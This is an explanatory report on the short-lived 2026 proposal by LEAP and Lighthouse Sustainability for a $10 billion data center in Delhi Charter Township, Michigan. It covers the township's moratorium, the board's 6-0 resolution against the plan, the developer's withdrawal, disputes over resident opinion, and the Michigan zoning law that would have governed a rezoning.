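# Delhi Township, Michigan, and the proposed $10 billion data center of 2026

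## What was proposed for Delhi Township, and by whom?

On October 27, 2026, a regional economic development group and a Colorado company announced that they were considering a $10 billion data center in Delhi Charter Township, a community of about 28,000 people just south of Lansing, Michigan's capital. Three days later, the township's elected board voted 6-0 against the idea and urged the developers to "cease all efforts" (House, 2026, *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*). On November 10, Roth (2026) reported in *Delhi Township no longer being eyed for data center project* that the site was out of consideration.

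When the plan ended, no technology company had agreed to occupy the data center, and nobody had applied to the township for permission to build it. Its backers said that residents would help decide what it looked like and whether it went ahead.

### Delhi Township and Holt

Delhi Charter Township (residents pronounce it "DEL-high") lies in Ingham County and covers 28.6 square miles of land. Its population grew from 25,877 in 2010 to 27,710 in 2020. Its main settlement, Holt, has no city or village government, so the township governs it. Reporters used "Holt" and "Delhi Township" more or less interchangeably for the location of the proposed data center.

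Townships are the basic unit of local government across most of Michigan. Of the state's 1,240 townships, 143 have a charter, which gives them powers of self-government between those of a village and those of a city. An elected board of a supervisor, a clerk, a treasurer and four trustees runs each charter township and adopts its zoning ordinance, the rules on what owners may build where. Any large developer in Delhi Township would therefore have had to deal with the board eventually.

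### Data centers and local land-use rules

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses servers, the computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Servers run day and night and turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so a data center needs a large power connection and a cooling system. The choice of cooling system matters to the neighbors. The University of Michigan's *Data Center Guidebook* (2026) describes a trade-off between a data center's water use and its energy use, which depends heavily on the cooling technology. Sealed systems use less water than systems that cool by evaporation, but generally more electricity.

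Data center size is usually measured by electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). In downtown Lansing, the British company Deep Green proposed a 24 MW data center on city-owned parking lots, which Gander Newsroom classed as a smaller-scale project. A hyperscale data center is a very large site that serves one or a few big technology companies and often draws hundreds of megawatts.

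Michigan's first hyperscale project is in Saline Township, a farming community south of Ann Arbor. High-voltage power lines drew the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the developer Related Digital to 250 acres of farmland there, and the finished site will use more electricity than a million homes, according to Bridge Michigan's *From soybeans to servers, tensions mount as data centers move into Michigan*. Related Digital's project page, *Saline Township*, lists a capacity of over 1 GW and three single-story buildings of 550,000 square feet each. The buildings will cover about 38 acres, or 15 percent of the land, so a site's acreage is a poor guide to how much of it a developer will build on. Business and state leaders broke ground on the $16 billion project in June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Company leaders optimistic “responsible development”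 of Saline data center will set example* (2026). Six days before the Delhi announcement, House (2026) reported in *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* that a vote in Van Buren Township had cleared the way for a site that should begin operating by late 2027.

Often one company develops a hyperscale site and another uses it. The developer finds land and power, obtains the permits and puts up the buildings. The end user, typically a large technology company, then leases or buys the buildings and runs its computers there. A developer can start work before it has an end user, but many details that interest the host community, such as the type of cooling, the number of permanent jobs and the pace of construction, depend on who the end user is.

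Local governments control such projects mainly through zoning. A zoning ordinance divides a township into districts and lists the land uses allowed in each. When a project does not fit its district, the developer can request a rezoning, which changes the uses allowed on that piece of land. WHMI's *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township* describes one such request in Howell Township, northwest of Detroit. The township's planning commission and then the county's recommended denial, but the decision rested with the township board. If the board denies a request, the applicant must wait a year before trying again.

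A township that has no rules for data centers may adopt a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for one kind of development, to give itself time to write some. Officials have to learn what the new use involves, fit it into the master plan (the long-term plan for how the community uses its land) and then revise the ordinance. Patterson, a specialist quoted in Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026), called six months to a year a "pretty tight timeline" for this work. Delhi Township had adopted a 12-month moratorium, due to expire in April 2027. Neighboring Lansing adopted a 182-day moratorium in July 2026, three months after Deep Green withdrew its downtown proposal, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

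Data centers were new to many of the officials who had to make these decisions. Communities in the Detroit area had asked for practical information, which led to Wayne Forward's *A Frequently Asked Questions Guide to Demystifying Data Centers for Local Governments* (2026). Its first question is what a data center is.

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) explain much of what followed in Delhi Township. An NDA is a contract that binds officials or others to keep a developer's plans secret. Developers want them for ordinary commercial reasons. News of a wealthy buyer pushes up the price of land, and technology companies prefer not to show competitors where they plan to expand. But an official who signs one may be unable to tell constituents about a project the official will later vote on. In a well-known case in western Michigan, Microsoft first filed its applications in Gaines, Dorr and Lowell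 townships through proxy firms, according to Gander Newsroom, and municipal officials there reportedly signed NDAs with the company. Hundreds of residents came to the public hearings, and overcrowding forced officials to reschedule some of them.

### The parties

The Lansing Economic Area Partnership (LEAP), a regional economic development group that local governments can join, announced the plan. Its president and CEO was Bob Trezise. LEAP had no zoning authority; its role was to present a site and a developer and to argue for them. Delhi Township had joined LEAP to promote its own development and learned of the plan from the group. The township withdrew from LEAP the day after the announcement.

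LEAP's partner was Lighthouse Sustainability, a Colorado-based developer. Ellis and Klemm (2026), in *Delhi Township considering data center resolution days after proposal made public*, name its heads as Gary Dorris and Paul Saferstein, who presented the plan with Trezise at a press conference on October 27. Dorris was the CEO. The company's stated focus was "environmental stewardship, energy affordability and community benefit," which is not evidence of experience. It has not been established whether Lighthouse had ever built a data center, a significant gap for a company proposing a $10 billion one. A data center developer does not need to have that much money itself, because an end user or outside investors can supply most of it, but it does need to persuade them, and a record of finished projects helps.

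Ascend Analytics, a software and consulting firm that serves power companies, also lists a Gary Dorris as its founder and executive chair, with a doctorate in applied economics and finance from Cornell University. The shared name does not prove that he is the head of Lighthouse. His biography describes a career in modeling power markets and advising on project finance, which is relevant to supplying a data center with electricity but is different work from building one.

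The land belonged to a holding company with ties to DTN Management, a property management company, according to House (2026), in *Amid furor over data center secrecy, Michigan developers try a new approach*. It is unclear whether Lighthouse had an option to buy the land, a partnership with the owner, only permission to explore the idea, or no agreement at all. The difference would have mattered if the dispute had continued, because a developer with a binding contract for the land has more to lose from a refusal, and more reason to fight it, than one with an informal understanding.

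LEAP and Lighthouse said they had not identified an end user, so residents could not know whose computers the site would house or what those computers would be used for.

### The site and the plan

LEAP had in mind the Holt Economic Opportunity Park, a 423-acre property off College Road. It covers about two-thirds of a square mile, a little over 2 percent of the township's land, and is some 70 percent larger than the Saline Township site. House described the property as sitting between industrial sites, a highway and residential developments. Developers look for highways and existing industry, but nearby residents would have to live beside whatever was built.

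The property's name suggests that someone had already marked it out for business development, but it is not established what earlier plans existed or who made them. The property's zoning in October 2026 is also not established, so it is unclear whether Lighthouse would have needed a rezoning or could have applied under the existing rules once the moratorium ended. Dorris thought the land had prospects beyond this project. The day after the board's vote, he told Ellis (2026), in *Data center plans unclear after Delhi Township meeting goes against proposal*, that the site held "a tremendous opportunity for the community in some form of development."

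The price was $10 billion, or about $360,000 for each resident of the township. The summary of the first story from WKAR, the area's public broadcaster, gives the price as "reportedly" $10 million (Witke, 2026, *Data center development proposed for Delhi Charter Township*). This is almost certainly a slip, because Ellis and Klemm gave $10 billion, and so did WKAR's own later story by Roth. The Saline Township project costs up to about $16 million per megawatt, so at that rate $10 million would not pay for a single megawatt. Ten billion dollars spread over the 700 MW that LEAP had in view is roughly $14 million per megawatt, which is close to the Saline figure. The comparison is rough, since one developer's total may include the computers and another's may cover only land, buildings and electrical equipment. How Lighthouse arrived at its total is not known, and without an end user it could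 hardly have been more than an estimate.

Accounts of the power demand also vary. Ellis and Klemm described a 700-megawatt plan, but a figure of up to 1 GW also circulated. The 300 MW difference is more than twelve times the size of the data center that Deep Green had wanted to build in Lansing. Both figures could be right if one counts only the computers and the other counts the whole campus with its cooling, or if one describes a first phase and the other the most that the land could hold, but it is unclear whether either explanation applies. Either figure would make the project a hyperscale data center, and at 1 GW it would have been close in size to the one in Saline Township.

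Ellis wrote that the project "dangled millions and millions in incentives and other benefits." The amounts, recipients and conditions are not established, nor is it clear whether the offer meant payments from the developer, the tax revenue that any large building produces, or both. The distinction matters because a township can write a negotiated payment into a contract, whereas tax revenue depends on assessments and on any exemptions that the state or the township grants.

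### A process before a project

The most unusual part of the proposal was that LEAP and Lighthouse went to the public first, whereas a developer typically starts by approaching the township board. "We're announcing a process today, not a project," Trezise told House. They held a press conference on October 27, followed by an online meeting for residents at 6:30 that evening. More public meetings were planned for the coming months, along with meetings of a citizens' advisory group. House's article describes the meetings as weekly in its main text but monthly in its opening summary, which would have meant either more than twenty meetings or about half a dozen by the end of the moratorium in April.

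LEAP would decide whether to take the plan further based on what residents said at these meetings. The developers promised to back off if the community said no. Otherwise, the meetings would shape a proposal, and an application would go to the township after that. Trezise treated the moratorium as an advantage because it left plenty of time to gather opinions before anyone could file.

The backers cited public anger at secrecy elsewhere as their reason. Other data center plans in Michigan had taken shape long before residents heard of them, and Trezise presented the Delhi process as a direct response: "We are literally answering what people have called for." He said people wanted to know everything, and to know it first. In Mason, the next city to the south, residents had demonstrated against possible data centers in September, before a town hall meeting with city officials. The announcement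 came exactly a week before the November 3 election, in a campaign where Ellis said Republicans and Democrats were racing to be the best opponent of data centers.

LEAP and Lighthouse said they had not discussed the project with local officials, signed any NDAs, identified an end user or begun filing land-use applications.

Township officials confirmed the first of these points, that no private talks had taken place, but did not see it as a virtue. They said they had known nothing about the plan, according to CBS News' *Delhi Township officials say they knew nothing about Holt-area data center plan*, and the township manager added that officials "have not, and will not, sign any non-disclosure agreements." Schwartz (2026), in *Delhi Township trustees to vote on opposing new data center*, reported that the news had caught officials off guard. The absence of an end user is harder to check,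 because only LEAP, Lighthouse and any company they had approached could know of talks with one. The absence of an application was not much of a concession, because a moratorium in force until April would have kept an application from proceeding.

There is a good argument for deliberately presenting a plan this thin. By the time a developer has an end user, a site plan and a signed contract for the land, so much money depends on the result that a public hearing can change only details. Residents who want real influence need to come in earlier, when many of their questions have no answers yet.

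Trezise had offered residents the chance to know everything, but that promise was hard to keep when there was little to know beyond a location, a price and a power figure. People who feared for their electricity bills or their wells could not get a firm answer because the developer did not yet know what the end user would require. Residents who wanted no data center at all also had no use for months of meetings to help design one.

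Leaving out the board also meant that Delhi Township's trustees, whom residents call when they hear of a $10 billion project nearby, had nothing to tell them on October 27. LEAP could reasonably say that briefing the board beforehand would have been the kind of private conversation that had angered people in other towns. It is less clear why LEAP could not have invited the board to the press conference to hear the news at the same time as everyone else. That would have kept the promise to residents without embarrassing the officials who would eventually have to vote.

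The promise to leave did not settle what would count as the community saying no. A vote of the elected board, the turnout at a meeting and a survey could produce different results. Dorris raised this problem himself on October 31, when he told Ellis that the outcry might not reflect the community's real opinions and that Lighthouse had not yet decided what to do.

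## How did the plan go from announcement to withdrawal in two weeks?

Lighthouse withdrew its plan for Delhi Township on November 9, 2026, thirteen days after LEAP presented it. The township had paused data center development six months before the announcement, and the pause shaped the timetable that followed.

### The moratorium of April 2026

Delhi Township approved its one-year moratorium in April, according to *Delhi Township data center deal appears to be withdrawn* (Ellis, 2026). The exact date is unclear. The township's *Board of Trustees* page lists regular meetings on the first and third Tuesdays of each month, so April 7 and April 21 are the most likely dates.

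People around Lansing were already debating data centers that month. Deep Green dropped its downtown proposal in April, and Michigan Public reported that Lansing's city council received a draft moratorium before the end of that month. Meridian Township, a suburb east of Lansing, adopted a moratorium on May 19, joining about 50 other Michigan communities, according to WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* (2026). Reporters at MLive calculated that the moratoriums covered more than 1,500 square miles, an area roughly the size of Rhode Island.

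Meridian Township's supervisor, Scott Hendrickson, described its pause on applications as a precaution, citing concerns about groundwater and electricity use. Delhi Township may have had similar reasons, but it is unclear what reasons its trustees gave or whether a particular developer's interest prompted them. Delhi Township's pause lasted a full year, at the upper end of the range in Michigan, compared with about six months in Meridian Township and Lansing.

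It is unclear how far Delhi Township had got with its new zoning rules by October. About six months of the moratorium remained when LEAP and Lighthouse made their announcement, and Ellis reported that the developers planned to spend those months pitching their plans. If the township and the developers had both gone ahead, officials would have been drafting general rules for data centers while LEAP held public meetings about one site. Supporters and opponents of the site would both have had a strong interest in those rules.

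### October 27 to 29: the announcement and the township's response

LEAP and Lighthouse held their press conference on Tuesday, October 27, and their first online meeting that evening. According to Ellis, the developers offered a community fund of $20 million or more and estimated that the project would bring in another $50 million in taxes. It is unclear what period the tax estimate covered.

Township officials, who had known nothing of the plan, responded within a day. On Wednesday, October 28, the township announced that it had left LEAP. That Wednesday was not a regular meeting day, and it is unclear whether the trustees voted to leave or whether the supervisor or the township manager decided.

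Leaving LEAP made the township's displeasure with the group public before the board had taken a formal position on the data center. It did not stop the plan, because LEAP had no say over zoning. By Friday morning, local coverage was partly about the quarrel, and WKAR's *Delhi Township Board to consider opposing data centers tonight* (2026) described tensions between township officials and the region's economic development leaders.

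Also on Wednesday, Schwartz reported that the trustees would hold a special meeting on Friday to vote on opposing the data center. On its usual schedule, the board would next have met on Tuesday, November 3, which was Election Day. The special meeting let the township answer the developers four days earlier and avoid taking up the matter on Election Day.

On Thursday, October 29, Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, said the project would have to win support from residents (Roth, 2026, *Whitmer says Delhi Township data center project will have to win local support*). This was close to what LEAP and Lighthouse had promised, so it did not put her at odds with them, but it gave them little reason to hope that the state would pressure township officials.

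### October 30: the special meeting

More people came on Friday evening than the room could hold. At one point the crowd outside the room was larger than the crowd inside, according to Ellis. Some people waited in a vestibule of the same building. The township had arranged no overflow space, Ellis reported the next day. The board still voted on Friday night.

The format left little room for discussion. Residents may speak on any subject at the beginning of the township's board meetings, but the trustees do not answer questions or discuss the comments with them. Delhi Township warns residents about this on its website because the practice has caused "confusion and disappointment in the past." The special meeting on October 30 let residents tell the board what to do, but someone who came to learn about the data center would probably have learned more from LEAP's online meeting.

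Nearly everyone who spoke or wrote to the board was skeptical of the data center or against it. Ellis described "a blistering night of criticism." Township officials counted hundreds of negative comments and fewer than ten supportive ones. It is unclear which objections came up most often, who, if anyone, spoke in favor, and whether Trezise or Dorris addressed the board.

Before the vote, township supervisor Eddie Montemayor accused Lighthouse of harassing residents with phone calls and misleading mailers. He said that the board "will not stand for that, or data centers in Delhi Township." Lighthouse's account of its support in the community did not settle the accusation.

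The board then passed its resolution 6-0, citing "overwhelming" opposition to the project and urging the developers to "cease all efforts." The board has seven seats, and it is unclear whether the seventh was vacant or its member was absent or recused.

The trustees had no application to deny, so they asked LEAP and Lighthouse to "cease all efforts." That went further than refusing a building, because it also meant dropping the public meetings and advisory group, which were all that LEAP had announced on Tuesday.

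It is less clear whether the board was also rejecting other data centers. House described the resolution as opposing the data center that LEAP and Lighthouse had pitched. WKAR had reported on the morning of the meeting that the board would consider opposing data centers in general, and Montemayor's remark was just as broad. The difference matters legally because Michigan law limits a township's power to ban a land use outright.

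House also reported that the township would have to rezone the property before anyone could build a data center on it. This made the vote on the resolution more serious for Lighthouse, because six of the seven people who would decide a rezoning request had now publicly opposed the project. The trustees had not decided such a request, however, and a later board could have taken a different view.

### October 31 to November 10: from the vote to the withdrawal

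On Saturday, October 31, Dorris told Ellis that Lighthouse still had "multiple courses of action" and questioned whether the outcry represented the community. He acknowledged that approval would be difficult after such a reaction, and predicted that the township would regret its opposition. He blamed knee-jerk reactions and township officials, above all the township manager, whom he accused of deciding the result beforehand.

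The timing of the meeting gives that complaint some support, though not much. The township had left LEAP and scheduled a vote on opposing the data center before residents could speak on Friday. However, officials had been hearing from residents by email, and the board was still free to reject the resolution. Even if the trustees had decided early, they may have read local opinion correctly.

The national election followed on Tuesday, November 3. Both parties were campaigning against data centers, so LEAP had chosen a week when few candidates would want to defend its plan. It is unclear why LEAP chose that week. The election put less direct pressure on the township trustees. Board members stand for election in presidential years, and six of the seven held terms running to 2028, so they could have waited until after the election without risking their seats. The township had appointed the seventh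 in 2025 to fill a vacancy, for a partial term ending in 2026.

On Monday, November 9, six days after the election and ten days after the vote, Lighthouse told LEAP that it was withdrawing, and LEAP announced this on its website. Ellis reported the news the next morning under a headline that the deal "appears to be withdrawn." By that afternoon, Roth was reporting definitively that the site was no longer under consideration, and connected the outcome to community pushback.

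LEAP's post is good evidence that the plan was over, since LEAP was one of its two backers and had no reason to announce its failure falsely. But the post is a secondhand account of Lighthouse's decision, and it is unclear whether the company separately confirmed the withdrawal or gave a reason for it. The developers had promised to back off if the community said no, and Lighthouse may have concluded that it did. Lighthouse may also have concluded that it could not get the rezoning, whatever residents thought. Dorris's comments on October 31 fit the second explanation better, because he doubted that the opposition was representative but accepted that approval would be hard to get.

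Lighthouse also had less to abandon than the $10 billion price suggests. Ellis described it in November as a "pre-development group," which usually means a company that prepares a site for others to build on. House had reported that the backers wanted to hear from the public before they looked for a company to build the data center. Lighthouse had no builder, end user or application, so the only commitment it had made public that it would break by leaving after thirteen days was its promise to hold meetings.

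### The site, the moratorium and LEAP after the withdrawal

The withdrawal ended one company's interest in the land. Dorris had hoped to help develop it in some form, but it is unclear whether he or the owner has pursued anything else. The site's boundaries are also slightly uncertain. Ellis and Klemm gave 423 acres as the size of the Holt Economic Opportunity Park, but Ellis later wrote of 423 acres "including" the park, which would mean that the developers were also interested in some neighboring land.

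The moratorium does not depend on Lighthouse and will run until April 2027 unless the board changes it. The township therefore still has to decide what its zoning ordinance should say about data centers, now without a specific proposal to consider. Under its usual schedule, the board would have met on November 17 and December 1. It is unclear whether the trustees considered the new rules at either meeting or have discussed extending the moratorium.

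It is also unclear whether the township has considered rejoining LEAP. Lighthouse's withdrawal ended the data center plan that caused the break, but it did not resolve the township's other complaint, about how it had learned of the plan.

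## Were the calls and mailers misleading, and did the opposition speak for residents?

On October 30, the board asked Lighthouse to "keep its promise and stop its proposal due to local opposition," according to Lansing City Pulse's *Newly-floated data center rejected by Delhi Township board* (2026). The board assumed that the community had said no, which Dorris disputed the next day. By then, the township's supervisor had accused his company of deceiving residents.

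There is too little evidence to confirm or reject the accusation of deceit. Dorris was right that a crowded meeting cannot measure opinion across a township, but his evidence of support was weaker than the township's evidence of opposition.

### The accusation about calls and mailers

Just before the vote, Montemayor said that Lighthouse was "harassing our citizens with phone calls and deceitful mailers" and hoped to bully the community, House reported. Montemayor was claiming that Lighthouse was behind the calls and mailers, that the calls were frequent or aggressive enough to be harassment, that the mailers contained something untrue, and that the company meant to intimidate people.

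Montemayor's charge is on record, but its truth is not established because it is unclear what the mailers said, what the callers asked, how many people they reached, or which statement he considered false.

Some calls and mailers probably did reach residents. Montemayor was speaking to a full room of people who would have known whether they had received calls, and residents would naturally complain to him as supervisor. His account is weaker evidence for the claim of deceit, which depends on the exact wording of the mailers. He was also arguing for a resolution that the board was about to pass.

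The plan became public on a Tuesday and Montemayor spoke that Friday evening, so anyone who got mail into homes by then had probably prepared it before the announcement or within hours of it. That is not suspicious in itself, since LEAP and Lighthouse needed some way to tell people about their public meetings. A card giving the date of an online meeting would have been ordinary public notice. The mail would have been misleading if it promised $50 million in taxes without explaining that this was an estimate for a project with no end user.

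The calls could have been a survey, a sales pitch or a mixture. In a genuine poll, callers choose people at random, ask neutral questions and record the answers. In an advocacy call, they urge people to support something. A "push poll" is advocacy disguised as a survey, in which callers ask loaded questions to spread a message and have little interest in the replies. Campaigns also run real surveys to test how people react to different arguments, and people can easily mistake these for push polls.

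A large number of calls would not show that the callers were dishonest, since even an honest poll might have annoyed residents of a township this small. Pollsters need about 400 completed interviews for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and most people they call do not take part. If 5 percent did, pollsters would have to call 8,000 people, more than a quarter of Delhi Township's population.

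It is unclear whether Lighthouse or LEAP answered the accusation directly. In the remarks Ellis reported, Dorris talked about the level of support for the project and the conduct of township officials. Lighthouse could have done much to settle the matter by publishing its mailers and call scripts, and anyone who had kept a mailer could have published it to support the accusation.

### How open the backers had been

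The accusation was especially damaging because LEAP and Lighthouse had promised what House called "radical transparency." Whether they kept that promise is easier to check than the accusation itself.

LEAP had been preparing the land for industrial redevelopment since 2024 with a $6.5 million grant from the Michigan Economic Development Corporation, the state's business development agency. It held an option to buy the site, and it had started working with Lighthouse earlier in 2026, according to House. Trezise said companies were interested in using the data center but did not name any, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Delhi Township terminates partnership with LEAP day after data center announcement* (2026).

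These facts are consistent with the backers' statements that they had no end user and no application, but they make Trezise's promise that people would "know everything first" look exaggerated. Residents heard about the data center at the same time as their elected officials, but after LEAP and Lighthouse had formed a partnership, and they did not learn which companies had shown interest. However, House's article on the announcement covered the grant, the option and the partnership, so residents could read about all three from the first day.

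The option and the grant also matter to the argument over who spoke for residents, because LEAP was going to judge the public's response itself and was hardly neutral after two years of work on the site.

The township said it was surprised, but it is unclear how much officials knew about LEAP's earlier work preparing the land. The township was a member of LEAP at the time.

### What the crowd and the messages showed

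The board met at the Sam Corey Senior Center, where a fire marshal stood outside the doors of the full room. Lansing City Pulse reported that more than 200 people could not get in. Some got in later, including William Lawrence, a candidate for Congress, who waited about an hour until enough people had left for him and others to speak. Adding the people outside to those inside would therefore count some people twice.

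It is also unclear how many of them lived in the township. Even 500 residents would have been less than 2 percent of the population.

That is still an impressive turnout for a Friday night, three days after the first news of the plan, and it shows that many people cared. But people chose whether to attend, so we can't tell from the turnout what everyone else thought. A worried resident of one of the housing complexes around the site had a much stronger reason to go than someone who mildly liked the idea of more tax revenue. Residents with evening shifts or small children may have stayed home whatever they thought.

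The messages to the township have the same weakness, but they deserve more weight because they were so one-sided, with hundreds against the plan and fewer than ten in favor. If "hundreds" means at least 200, opposing messages outnumbered supportive ones by more than 20 to 1. Supporters could have outnumbered opponents in the township only if opponents were more than 20 times as likely as supporters to write in.

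Such a gap is possible. Suppose 10,000 residents opposed the data center and 10,000 supported it. If 4 percent of the opponents and about one in 1,100 supporters wrote to the township, it would receive 400 negative messages and nine positive ones. People complain more readily than they praise, but this would be an extreme difference. The calculation also assumes that each person sent one message and that none came from outside the township. It is not established whether officials checked either assumption.

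The count therefore makes a large majority in favor hard to believe, but it does not show what share of residents were opposed. Many people may not have had an opinion yet, which would have been reasonable after three days with no end user and few details. If so, Dorris could have been right that the outcry did not represent the whole community, even if no silent majority supported him.

If Lighthouse did send mailers and make calls, the shortage of supportive messages is stronger evidence that support was weak, because residents who liked the plan would have had some encouragement to speak up. How much stronger depends on whether the company asked residents to contact the board.

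### Dorris's evidence of support

Some residents liked the idea. On the day of the announcement, House described the reaction on Facebook as "immediate and mixed," with some people outraged and others looking forward to the economic gains.

Dorris went further and told Ellis that his team, using Facebook sentiment software, was seeing more positive responses than negative ones and had identified 30 supportive people. Such software classifies posts and comments as positive or negative by their wording, so it can misread sarcasm. Its results also depend heavily on which pages are searched, since comments under a developer's own posts may differ greatly from those in a neighborhood group. It is unclear which pages Lighthouse searched, whether the 30 people lived in Delhi Township, or whether anyone checked the results by hand.

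Thirty people would be about one in every 920 residents. The comparison with critics is even less convincing. If the software found 30 supporters and they outnumbered the critics, it found fewer than 30 critics in a week when more than 200 people could not get into a meeting about the project, so it must have missed most of the opposition. But the 30 supporters and the balance of responses may have come from separate counts, in which case the number of critics is unknown.

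Dorris's complaint about the township manager, Tracy Miller, was also about representation. He believed that the board "largely follows" her lead and that this served residents badly. As elected officials, the trustees could take a position for the township without first surveying residents, but this does not prove that most residents agreed with them.

### What an opinion poll could add

A poll with a random sample would have answered Dorris's objection much better than another meeting. Pollsters seek out people who would never write to a township board, so their views count as much as those of residents who do. A sample of 400 could have detected a 60-40 split, but not a 51-49 one. It is unclear whether Lighthouse, the township or anyone else commissioned such a poll. A petition, if residents circulated one, would have shown only how many people were willing to sign for one side.

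The meetings and advisory group that LEAP and Lighthouse had planned would not have solved the problem either, because people would also have chosen whether to take part.

Polls of larger areas are a poor substitute. A survey of 600 Michigan adults would include, on average, one or two people from Delhi Township, and a national survey of 1,000 would most likely include none. Such polls are still useful as a starting point. If most people in Michigan opposed a data center near their homes, Dorris would need a reason to think that Delhi Township was different. The offer of a community fund of at least $20 million might be one, but the housing around the site would be a reason to expect opposition.

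A poll's wording also affects its results. People may accept data centers somewhere in Michigan but object to one near their home. A question that mentions tax revenue will tend to get more favorable answers than one that mentions electricity bills. Few respondents are likely to picture a 700 MW campus when a pollster says only "data center."

Both parties opposed data centers during the election campaign, as Ellis noted, which is indirect evidence that opposition extended well beyond people who go to township meetings. Candidates have good reason to find out what voters want, although they also court small groups that feel strongly. Voters in other communities decided ballot measures on data centers on November 3. A secret ballot is a better test of opinion than a meeting, but those results cannot show what residents of Delhi Township would have chosen.

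## What legal force did the board's vote have?

The board's resolution had almost no legal force. With no application before them, the trustees had decided nothing about the site's zoning, and LEAP and Lighthouse had no legal duty to stop. The board could have repealed the resolution at its next meeting.

The resolution still mattered because Lighthouse needed a rezoning from the same trustees. The *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006), the state law that governs local zoning, requires a majority of the board's members to approve a rezoning, which is four votes on a board of seven. Even with the support of whoever held the seventh seat, Lighthouse would have had to change the minds of three of the six trustees who had opposed its plan.

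The resolution also could not ban data centers from the township. A lasting ban would have to be part of the zoning ordinance, which the board can change only after public notice, a hearing and a vote. Even then, state law limits what a township may ban.

### How a rezoning works

A rezoning usually starts with an application from the landowner or a developer with the owner's agreement. The owner may offer in writing to limit how the land will be used, for example by capping noise or building height, and the township may accept those limits as conditions of the rezoning. The township cannot demand such an offer. If the owner does not meet the conditions within the agreed time, the land returns to its old zoning.

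The planning commission, which advises the board, then holds at least one public hearing. The township must announce the hearing in a newspaper at least 15 days ahead and notify the owners and occupants of property within 300 feet of the land. Under that rule, most of the people who came to the October 30 meeting would probably not have received a letter about a hearing on the same site.

After the hearing, the commission sends the board its recommendation and a summary of the public's comments. The county's planners have 30 days to comment, unless the county has waived its right to review township zoning. Neither the commission's recommendation nor the county's comments bind the board, which may hold another hearing before it votes. If the board approves the rezoning, the township must publish a notice within 15 days, and the change normally takes effect seven days after publication.

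During those seven days, any registered voter in the township can put the rezoning on hold by filing a notice of intent to petition against it. Petitioners then have until 30 days after publication to collect signatures equal to 15 percent of the township's votes in the last election for governor. If 12,000 people in Delhi Township had voted for governor, for example, petitioners would have needed 1,800 signatures. With enough valid signatures, the rezoning takes effect only if voters approve it, so voters could have blocked it even if Lighthouse had won over four trustees. A developer cannot use the same procedure to overturn a refusal, because a refusal creates no new ordinance to put on the ballot.

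A developer who gets a rezoning still needs approval for a site plan, the drawings that show what will go where. The township has much less freedom at that stage, because the Act requires it to approve a site plan that complies with the ordinance and other applicable laws. A similar rule covers special land uses, which an ordinance allows in a district only after officials review each case. Trustees who object to a project as a whole therefore have their best chance to stop it when they vote on the rezoning.

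An applicant who loses can go to court. The Act provides for appeals from the zoning board of appeals, a separate body that hears disputes about how officials apply the ordinance, but not from a refused rezoning. In Saline Township, the developer and landowners instead filed a lawsuit in the county circuit court.

The township starts such a case with an advantage. According to the law firm Dalton and Tomich, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Kyser* (2010) that courts must presume a zoning ordinance is valid, so the challenger has to prove that the ordinance advances no reasonable governmental interest. That is difficult when neighbors can point to noise, traffic or a strained power supply. Developers have a stronger argument when a township has excluded a land use altogether.

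### The rule against exclusionary zoning

Section 207 of the Act forbids a zoning ordinance or decision that has "the effect of totally prohibiting" a land use in a township when there is a "demonstrated need" for that use in the township or the surrounding area. The rule does not apply if the use is unlawful or the township has no appropriate location for it. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan, a policy research organization, traces the rule to 1978, when many local governments had effectively prohibited low-income housing such as mobile home parks.

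A township can declare that it wants no data centers without violating section 207, because a claim under that section must challenge a zoning ordinance or zoning decision. The October 30 resolution was probably neither, since it changed no rule and decided no request. The same is true of Montemayor's remark that the board would not stand for data centers in the township.

A township can also break the law without declaring a ban. If its ordinance lists the uses allowed in each district and data centers aren't on the list, they may be excluded, and the board could keep them out by refusing every rezoning request. It is not established whether Delhi Township's ordinance allowed data centers in any district before the moratorium.

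The prohibition also has to be total. Refusing to rezone 423 acres off College Road would not violate section 207 if a data center could be built elsewhere in the township. But the Act does not define what counts as the same land use. A township might allow a 20 MW data center in an industrial district and argue that it had met its obligation. A developer could reply that a 700 MW campus is a different use, which the township still prohibited everywhere.

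Section 207 concerns the effect of zoning, so trustees' motives are not central to it. Montemayor's remark could still have hurt the township in a later lawsuit, because developers who challenge a refusal often also claim it was arbitrary. A supervisor's promise to accept no data centers could suggest that an application's merits had never mattered.

Delhi Township would have had trouble arguing that it had no appropriate location. LEAP had spent two years preparing the property for industrial redevelopment with state money, and the land lies beside industrial sites and a highway. The township's best reply would have been that there is housing nearby and that a campus drawing 700 MW differs from an ordinary factory. Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises municipalities, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* that some communities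 may lack suitable land or resources. He was thinking mainly of rural areas, and considered industrial or previously developed land a better place for data centers.

### What counts as a demonstrated need

The Act does not define "demonstrated need" either, and much of a case against a data center ban would depend on it.

Developers can cite Michigan's sales tax exemption for data centers as evidence that the state needs them. The Sun Times News reported that the plaintiffs in the Saline Township lawsuit called a data center a legitimate land use that the state and county encouraged. David Landry, the lawyer who would have defended the township in court, told residents that the plaintiffs had shown evidence of a need. He added that the "surrounding area" could reasonably include all of Washtenaw County. On that reading, a developer in Delhi Township could have looked for evidence of need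 throughout Ingham County, including Lansing, where Deep Green had recently wanted to build.

The Citizens Research Council doubted that hyperscale developers could show a local need, or even a statewide one. The history of the rule supports that doubt. Mobile home park residents need to live near their work and families, but a hyperscale data center can serve users thousands of miles away, so strong world demand for computing does not prove that the Lansing area needs one. A township could also argue that the sites in Saline and Van Buren townships would meet any need Michigan had.

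The Council's reading fits the wording of section 207 better, because the section refers to a need in a particular area, and a company's wish to build there is weaker evidence of that need. Lighthouse also had no end user, so it could not have said whose need the data center would meet. Relying on this argument would still be risky for a township, because a judge might accept the tax exemption and the region's existing proposals as enough evidence of need.

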